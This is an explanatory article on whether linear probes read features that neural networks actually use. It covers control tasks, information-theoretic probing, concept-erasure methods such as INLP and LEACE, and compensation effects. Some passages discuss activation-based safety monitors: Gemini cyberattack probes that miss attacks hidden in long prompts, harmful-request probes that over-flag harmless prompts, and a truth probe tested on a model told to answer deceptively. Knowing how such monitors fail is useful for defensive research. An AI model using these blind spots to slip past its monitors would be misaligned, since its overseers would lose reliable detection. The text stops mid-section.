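# Whether linear probes find features a model actually uses

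## What a linear probe shows and what it leaves open

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property of the input from a neural network's internal activity, such as the tense of a sentence, the part of speech of a word, or the piece on a square of a game board. The network stays frozen during training, so the probe measures its internal state without changing it. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, that state must carry some information about the property. Probes take little compute, often succeed, and are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. But a probe can also read a property that the network never uses, so its success alone doesn't show that the network uses the property.

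### Activations, directions and the probe

For each input, a network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every layer. A language model does this separately for each position in the text. An activation has a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running sum at each position. Every layer reads from the sum, computes something, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and notes that information added to it persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. An activation halfway through a model can therefore contain information left over from earlier steps as well as information the model is about to use.

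A direction is a unit vector v in the space of activations, and the component of an activation h along it is the number v · h. Researchers discuss directions more often than individual entries because the entries of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space, and the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would not change the model's behavior.

The usual working hypothesis is that a network stores each feature of the input along its own direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an activation as a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The paper gives a reason to expect this, which is that a neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a feature stored along a direction in one step. It could not do so if the feature were stored nonlinearly.

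A linear probe computes the same sort of weighted sum. In the form that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it, the probe takes an activation h and outputs

prediction = softmax(Wh + b),

where W holds one row of weights for each possible answer, b holds one offset for each, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only W and b. With two possible answers, the prediction depends on h only through the difference between the two rows of W. Scaled to unit length, that difference is the probe's direction, and the probe simply compares the activation's component along it with a threshold.

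Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at many points in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error fell from 99% on the input image to 31% at the last block probed. Deeper layers compute everything from earlier ones, so they cannot hold more information about the image. The error falls because the network gradually converts that information into a form from which a linear classifier can predict the category. The probes predicted the same categories the network was trained to predict, and the network's last layer is itself a linear classifier for them, so there was little reason to ask whether the network used the information. That question arises when researchers probe for something else, such as the tense of a sentence in a network whose task has no obvious connection to tense.

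### Decodable, used, and used along that direction

Readers may draw three claims of very different strength from a successful probe. The weakest is that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations better than a suitable baseline. A baseline is needed because probes can predict some properties even from the activations of untrained networks. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%.

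A stronger claim is that the network uses the property. This requires that changing the property's representation inside the network changes the output in the way the property's role predicts. An even stronger claim is that the network uses the property along the probe's own direction, which requires that changing only that component has the predicted effect. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a set of course notes on interpretability, warns that a successful probe proves neither that the model uses the information causally nor that it uses it in the way the probe does.

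Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the gap between what a probe finds and what the network uses to how probes are trained. Researchers first train the network on its own task, then train the probe on the network's activations without reference to that task. The probe's training therefore does not favor features the network relies on.

Linear probes are arguably better evidence of what a model uses than more powerful probes are. If a property is linearly readable, the next layer could read it too, whereas a more powerful probe might compute something that the network never did. But a successful linear probe doesn't show that the next layer does read the property. The evidence Belinkov collects is mixed. Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property is to extract, the more a model's predictions tend to agree with it, while Tamkin and colleagues found a mismatch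 between the features that score well under probing and those that matter when the model is trained further on the same task.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows that some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose each activation has two coordinates, (a, b), where b is now a coordinate and not the probe's offset. Every activation in the data is either (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), so a and b always match. The network's output is the sign of a. A probe that uses only b predicts the output with 100% accuracy, on new data as well as old, although b has no effect on the output.

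More data of the same kind will never expose the problem. An intervention will. This is a deliberate change to an activation while the network is running, after which the experimenter looks at the output. Starting from (+1, +1), the possibilities are these:

| Intervention | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (+1, +1) | +1 |
| Reverse b | (+1, −1) | +1 |
| Reverse a | (−1, +1) | −1 |
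| Reverse the component along the diagonal | (−1, −1) | −1 |

The last row shows the direction that ordinary training would find. If a probe takes both coordinates as input and starts from zero weights, training updates both weights identically, because a and b are equal in every example. The probe ends up pointing along the diagonal, halfway between the two coordinates. Reversing the component along that direction flips the output, so the direction passes the test even though b has no effect on the output. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model uses b.

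Interventions come in two main kinds. Removal deletes the component along a direction v, by replacing h with h − (v · h)v, and shows whether the network needs that direction. Editing replaces the component with the value it would have for a different input, and shows whether that change is enough to change the output. In the network above, both show that b has no effect on the output, but the two can give different results. If the output were the sign of 2a + b, removing a would leave the output unchanged, because b would still give the right answer, but reversing a would flip it. If the output were +1 only when a + b exceeds 1.5, removing b from (+1, +1) would change the output, but raising b to +1 in (−1, −1) would not be enough to make it +1. So when a removal causes no damage, the network may have a second copy of the information, and when an edit fails, the output may also depend on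 something the edit didn't change.

All of these tests put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, because the activation (+1, −1) never occurs in the data. This is harmless with two coordinates and a known rule, but a large edit to a real network can produce behaviour that is poor evidence of how the network normally operates.

### Decoding a property that the task does not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether networks encode a property that their training task gives them no reason to track. The networks learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers started with MultiNLI, a standard collection with 392,702 training pairs, and kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied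 in this set, it could not help a network choose between answers. They built a similar set in which every subject was singular, and another in which every direct object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of the unrestricted collection.

They then froze the networks and trained probes on separate sentences that varied in the property. One of the networks was a BiLSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, with its internal states averaged into one vector. The probe recovered tense with 82.79% accuracy from the version trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.93% from the version trained on ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. For subject number the two figures were 78.81% and 79.53%, and for object number 75.48% and 76.11%. Across four network designs and three properties, the restricted training lowered the probe's accuracy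 by at most 2.6 points, and in two of the twelve comparisons the probe did slightly better on the network that did not need the property. The words that carried the property did not overlap between the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe could not have reached these accuracies by memorising them.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the input vectors that represent individual words, which had already been trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probes' accuracy on the restricted networks fell to between roughly 61% and 71%. That was still above chance, and still about the same whether or not the property could help with the task.

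One weakness of the design is that the rules for labelling tense agreed with an existing set of labels only about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped into the past-tense set. An artificial task in the same paper does not have this problem. The networks read pairs of strings made of the letters a, b and c, and had to decide whether the two strings began with the same letter. Every string began with a or b, and a random half of them contained a c later on. A BiLSTM solved the task perfectly, yet a probe on its internal state detected whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy. Networks with smaller internal states kept less of this useless information, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation.

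The probes in these experiments were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 200 units, and linear probes might well have scored lower. But the relevant comparison keeps the probe fixed and varies only whether the training task rewards the property, and probing accuracy barely changed between the two cases.

### What Nanda's list asks for

In 2022–23 Neel Nanda published a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this branch of interpretability try to reverse-engineer networks into circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Item 6.43 is titled "Probing" and has very little text under it. It is part of a broader request to test how well techniques from the rest of interpretability work by applying them to circuits that researchers already understand.

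Under the item itself, Nanda asks only a narrower question, whether probing can supply evidence for or against the predictions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. One of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 had two dimensions and five features, each absent 80% of the time. Its four most important features formed two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. Nanda suggests looking for such pairs first, and also mentions the prediction that features which tend to occur together lie closer to right angles. Superposition makes probes harder to interpret, because the component along one feature's direction picks up traces of the others that overlap with it.

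So the item does not mention information that the model doesn't use, but the broader request, applied to probing, amounts to a concern about it. When researchers understand a circuit, they know which features it uses, so they can check whether a probe finds those features or only something correlated with them.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) study a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They call probing "correlational, not causal" and test by intervention whether the network uses what their probes found. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post about the same network, Nanda raises several separate doubts. The probe itself might be computing the feature, a possibility that control tasks (tasks with random labels) address. The feature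 might be an accident, or a vestige of something else. And even if the feature is not an accident and the network uses it, the probe might have detected something that the network later derives from it.

### Explanation and detection

Whether it matters that a model uses the feature a probe finds depends on the probe's purpose. The claim that a model chooses between "is" and "are" using a stored representation of grammatical number is a claim about mechanism, so it requires evidence that the model uses that representation. A probe meant to flag requests for help with cyberattacks needs to be accurate on requests it has not seen before. If the model represents "this is an attack" along some direction, the probe can read that direction even if the model never uses it.

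Google DeepMind has built probes of this second sort for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and measured their errors on data that differed from the training data. The simplest was a linear probe that averages its score over all the tokens (words and word fragments) in a prompt. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of ordinary code.

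Averaging is the likely cause, because a request that takes up a thousandth of the prompt contributes a thousandth of the score. A linear probe trained in the same way, but scored by the highest value of a moving average, missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, which learns how much weight to give each token within a short sliding window, missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 11.48% of those conversations. Their findings went into probes that now run in Gemini products. They could not have chosen among these designs by proving that Gemini itself relies on a probe's direction.

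A monitor can still fail because it reads the wrong feature. In the two-coordinate network, an alarm that reads b works perfectly until a and b disagree on some input. An error rate on new data measures that risk directly, but only for the kinds of data tested. For example, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes for harmful requests clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

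## Checking that the model, not the probe, supplies the answer

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training. If an activation preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from the activation that it could have learned from the input. John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a classifier on a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

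### Random labels for each word

The standard check comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), the paper that the post accompanies. Their main test was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns every word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. The network was ELMo, a 2018 language model that starts with a vector for each word and adjusts it for context in two layers.

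Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each word type, or distinct word, and relabelled the corpus to match. If "run" drew the adjective tag, every "run" was labelled an adjective. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, which is called a control task. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

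The tags must be random so that ELMo cannot already have learned them. Every occurrence of a word must also get the same tag. If each occurrence got its own random tag, even a probe that memorised its training data perfectly would score near chance on new sentences. With one tag per word, that probe correctly tags every test word that also occurred in training.

These are some of the results on ELMo's first layer, in percent:

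| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. The small gain on the real tags may therefore come from the probe's greater capacity to memorise. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags.

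Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of this capacity while barely reducing accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also worked for part-of-speech tagging, presumably because the real task follows general rules that take fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary tags. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also helped at the right strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time. It did not reliably make the hidden-layer probes more selective, but it raised the linear probe's selectivity to 29.8.

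Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective there (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may be due only to its being closer to the input, which makes it easier to identify each word with a probe, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

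Hewitt's post adds that this result "merely reopens the question". A layer could become more selective just by discarding word identity, without representing parts of speech any better.

The check still catches errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe reading a Llama model ranked an object's correct colour among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, compared with 88.2% on the control labels. The control matched or beat the real probe in all six models, so the probe's apparent success was not evidence that any of them supplied the answer.

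### What the random labels measure

Control tasks rest on the assumption that a probe's accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy whose parameters they had reset to random values. Accuracy should have been the same for both, but the linear probe scored 48.75% on the trained model and 35.76% on the random one, and a probe with hidden layers scored 69.58% and 45.71%.

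They also tried a method without a separate classifier. It trains a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. On real tags, this method scored 94.28% with the trained model and 13.14% with the random one, barely better than always guessing the most common tag. It therefore seems to learn very little by itself. But it also scored 74.48% on the control task with the trained model, so its selectivity was only 19.80, the lowest of the three methods, compared with 40.81 for the linear probe.

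The objection is correct, though limited in scope. The network can't have learned random labels, but the probe still has to identify each word from its activations, and some activations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang rely on this difference when they compare layers, and they describe accuracy as a joint product of the probe and the representation. Selectivity is still useful for comparing two ordinary probes that read the same activations. Comparing an ordinary probe with the prompting method is less fair, because the method's prefix influences GPT-2's computation, while an ordinary probe only reads the result.

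The same dependence explains how selectivity can be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative values for the length of a word's link to its head and for the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties depend heavily on context. The random labels are easier to decode because they depend only on word identity, which a linear probe can easily read from the residual stream. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily as the model trained, so a negative value is poor evidence that a property is absent.

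### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and an activation R, which is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss equals H(T | R) plus a term for how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Because this term is never negative, the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate of the information present, and deliberately weakening a probe only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation,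 although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

They point out an awkward consequence of their definition. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about the language but nothing about the network.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, agreed that a low loss can come from an informative activation or from a probe that has learned the task well. They also showed that control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which randomises the activations instead of the labels, have nearly the same error in theory. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16 in three languages.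 They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gave correlations just as low.

Pimentel and colleagues concede a better defence of simple probes. A network may make information easier for later layers to extract without changing the amount of it. For anyone asking what a network uses, ease of extraction matters more than the total amount.

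Ease of extraction can be measured by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) compares this measure with accuracy on real and random tags. On ELMo's first layer, shrinking the probe's hidden layers from 500 units to 50 lowered accuracy on the random tags from 92.1% to 82.7%. The real tags had the same description length with both probes, and the random tags had one five to eight times as long. Description length therefore separated the two tasks clearly even with the larger probe, whose accuracies on them were only 5.7 points apart.

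### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Random word labels test for one shortcut, memorising words. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents them as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context, but recent studies often add other baselines. For example, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels to measure how the probe scores when there is no real pattern to learn. It also trains a classifier on short character sequences from the text to measure how well the wording predicts the labels without the language model.

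The text-only comparison matters most when the answer is almost explicit in the input. *Conditional probing* (2021) handles such cases by training one probe on a baseline, such as the original word vectors, and another on the baseline together with the activation. Any improvement of the second probe over the first comes from information that the activation adds.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper limit. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs can achieve, the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe's result then becomes the share of the headroom that it recovers:

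(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

One of Garg's examples is a well-known claim that Llama-2 models represent geography. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from the models' activations on the places' names. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91, meaning that its predictions explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates. But predictions from spelling alone, using counts of two- to four-letter sequences, reached 0.61. Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, the highest possible value, so the probe recovered (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77% of the headroom, which here is the variation that spelling could not explain.

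For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the same model's probe scored 0.36, within the floor's margin of error. The smaller model's probe scored 0.22. Place names in the city often contain a borough or a number, which can indicate the location, so these scores are not evidence that either model has an internal map of New York.

A change in the data can lower a probe's score by lowering the ceiling. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. On a different mix of studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the answer. The share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the drop in R² doesn't show that the network's representation deteriorated.

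These percentages depend on the choice of floor and ceiling. A better spelling-based classifier would raise the floor and shrink the share credited to Llama-2, while setting the ceiling to 1 makes that share look too small. Garg therefore treats the figures for published language-model probes as approximate.

### Matching the position

Sometimes a probe's shortcut is to detect where an activation comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took the activation at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. Some activations led the second run to the correct answer, and a linear probe learned to recognise them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's average score over 25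 tasks was 0.836. This score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen successful activation above an unsuccessful one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. The first gives every activation at a given position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave every occurrence of a word the same tag. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but changes which questions succeed. Probes trained on these labels scored 0.615 and 0.552, respectively. The shuffled control tests the shortcut more directly, because a probe that relied only on each position's success rate would do equally well on the real and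 shuffled labels. The probe trained on real labels outperformed the shuffled control on every task, for both Llama and a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even so, the controls do not validate the probe's direction. The median cosine similarity between the Llama probes' weights and the difference between the average successful and unsuccessful activations was only 0.30 (1 would mean the same direction). A classifier may weight some dimensions only to cancel noise in others, so its direction can differ considerably from the one along which the two groups differ.

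### Passing the checks without being used

All of these checks measure only what a probe can predict, without changing the network's computation, so a probe can pass them and still read information that the network ignores. For example, the tense probes of Ravichander and colleagues could not have relied on memorised words, yet they succeeded on networks that had no use for tense. A probe that reads b in the two-coordinate network would also pass, because b does carry the property.

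## Removing the information and watching the model's behaviour

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the activations and measuring how much worse the model becomes at its own task. If a language model relies on parts of speech to predict words, deleting that information should make its predictions worse.

The experiments used BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words. BERT's last layer produces an activation of 768 numbers for each word, and an output layer turns these numbers into a prediction of that word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so the task was mostly to reproduce it. BERT predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time.

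### Amnesic probing, step by step

Amnesic probing starts with an ordinary linear probe. If the probe is no more accurate than always guessing the most common label, the property is not linearly decodable and there is nothing to remove.

If the probe succeeds, the next step is removal. Elazar and colleagues used iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier with a weight matrix W, which has one row per label, and then projects every activation onto the null space of W, the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0:

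h′ = Ph, where P = I − W⁺W.

Here I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. Since WPh = 0 for every h, the classifier now outputs the same label for every input. If W has a single row, P removes the component of h along that row's direction. But a new classifier trained on the projected activations can often still predict the property, because other directions carry part of the same information. INLP therefore repeats the training and projection until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

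The altered activations then go to the output layer, and the experimenter measures how often BERT still predicts the right word. Any large deletion will lower accuracy somewhat, so the first control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If BERT uses the property, removing the property's directions should lower accuracy more than removing random ones.

The second control, gold-label restoration, checks whether the damage could be due to INLP also deleting something that merely correlates with the property. The experimenter appends a short vector encoding the correct label to each altered activation and retrains the output layer. If word accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. Elazar and colleagues argue that Hewitt and Liang's random word labels would not work as a control here, because deleting whatever predicts those labels deletes word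 identity, which BERT needs.

### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties. Before any removal, word accuracy was 94.12% on the data for the first three properties and 94.00% on the data for the other three. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After restoring gold labels |
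|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

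A probe can tell whether a word starts a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing the fine-grained part of speech, which is about as easy to decode, made them much worse. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only about 0.09. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with six properties only a near-perfect correlation could be distinguished from chance, and because INLP removed very different numbers of directions for each property.

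The kind of mistake BERT made is more informative. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners (words such as "the") from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". We would expect such errors if BERT had lost information about what sort of word the sentence needed.

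Hiding the word also changed the result for phrase boundaries. Removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%. Random removal left accuracy slightly higher, at 57.46% and 57.27% respectively. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so the experiment with visible words may understate what it uses.

Some of the accuracy recovered through gold-label restoration may come from the retraining. Accuracy often ended up above its original level, and retraining with the labels added 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

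### Removing too much

For dependency labels, INLP removed 738 directions from a space of 768 dimensions. This leaves hardly any information of any kind, so the drop to 7.05% is weak evidence that the model relies on grammar in particular.

INLP removes so much because it targets the wrong directions. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. Making those averages equal is therefore enough to remove a property linearly. A trained classifier's direction can differ from the direction between the averages, as it did for Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes.

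A two-dimensional case makes this concrete. Suppose that every activation has the form (y + n, n), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the property and n is unrelated information that averages zero. A classifier can read y exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. The three removal methods leave the following:

| Method | What remains of (y + n, n) |
|---|---|
| INLP, first round | (y/2 + n, y/2 + n) |
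| INLP, second round | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (0, n) |
| LEACE | (n, n) |

After one round of INLP, y is still partly readable. After two rounds, neither y nor n is readable. Mean projection removes the direction in which the average activations for the two labels differ, which here is the first coordinate. With more than two labels, it removes one direction per label, running from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared a single such projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less.

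LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change that equalises the averages:

h′ = h − M⁺QM(h − μ).

In this formula, μ is the average activation, and M rescales the space so that all directions vary equally and independently. Q then picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example, LEACE computes y from both coordinates and subtracts it from the first, so n remains in both.

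*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six BERT experiments with all three methods. These are the word accuracies with the word visible, starting from 94.12%, with the results of removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
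|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.6 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those two results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. For fine part of speech, this reverses the original finding. The main reason seems to be that INLP happened to need more rounds the second time and removed 765 directions instead of 585, enough that random removal also did severe damage.

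Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. They passed the random control every time, and restoring the gold labels brought accuracy back to between 96% and 97%. The new results support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are much smaller. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original study and by 4 with LEACE. The results from mean projection and LEACE still differ by several points, so these drops are rough estimates of a property's importance. The published figures also come from a single run.

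Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for phrase boundaries and named entities, so they did not retest either property. INLP tends to remove too much, but that can't easily explain the result for phrase boundaries, because the extra damage would have made phrase boundaries look more important, not less.

### Removing too little

All three methods remove only what a linear classifier can read. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use the information that remains.

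Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured incomplete removal and collateral damage separately. They tested BERT on choosing verb forms in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They altered BERT's representation of the subject's number and checked the result with probes trained on separate data. After a complete removal, the probe for the subject's number should assign equal probability to singular and plural. If there is no collateral damage, the output of the probe for the other noun's number should not change.

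On scales where 1 is perfect, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for leaving the other noun unaffected, at the setting that best balanced the two. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers to switch the number instead of deleting it, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Because the classifiers were the same, the problem appears to be deletion itself. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because deletion has no natural example to aim for. English subjects are either singular or plural, so no sentence produces an activation without grammatical number, and a probe applied to such an activation may give an arbitrary answer. If that is right, part of the low score comes from the probes used to check the result. The study did not test mean projection or LEACE.

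### When removal does no damage

If removing a property leaves performance unchanged, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the property, partly because the model may have already used it in an earlier layer. The main BERT experiment altered only the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier, so the probe on the last layer may be detecting information that BERT no longer uses. When they hid the words and removed the boundaries from one layer at a time, word prediction suffered most from removing phrase ends at layer 6 and phrase starts at layers 5 and 7.

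Later layers can also restore information removed from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues left the words visible to BERT and removed coarse part of speech from each of its first seven layers in turn. Probes on the layers that followed lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points when the removal was from a later layer. Presumably the early activations still identified the word, and BERT could use that to work out its part of speech again.

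Belrose and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of recovery by applying LEACE at every layer. They fitted it to one layer at a time, starting from the bottom, because each removal changes the activations above it. Removing part of speech raised the number of bits the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model needed to encode each byte of text from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions made no difference. An older removal method raised the figure to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 achieved by a predictor that uses only token frequencies. So even when removing a property clearly does more damage than removing random directions, the amount of damage depends heavily on how cleanly the method removes the property.

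Compensation also occurs when researchers disable a whole component instead of removing a property. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between positions, with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted word than it had in the intact model, which made up for part of the loss.

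Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this apparent repair doesn't involve anything new switching on. They gradually weakened the main true-or-false signal in four language models and measured how 81 later directions responded. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Suppose a component adds 10 points to the right answer and a later one, reacting to it, subtracts 4. Disabling the first component also ends the subtraction, so the measured loss is only 6 and the component looks less important than it is.

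A 2026 forum proposal would require a direction to detect a behaviour, steer it when added or subtracted, and stop it when removed. A direction the model really uses could fail the last test if the rest of the model compensates for the removal. The proposal's evidence covers only two behaviours in four model families, and its results table lists one of the detectors at chance.

### Removing parts of a truth probe

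Removal can also show which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, September 2026) studies a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. The researchers broke the probe down with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They then counted how often removing a set of features flipped the model's answer between "True" and "False" when it was instructed to answer deceptively.

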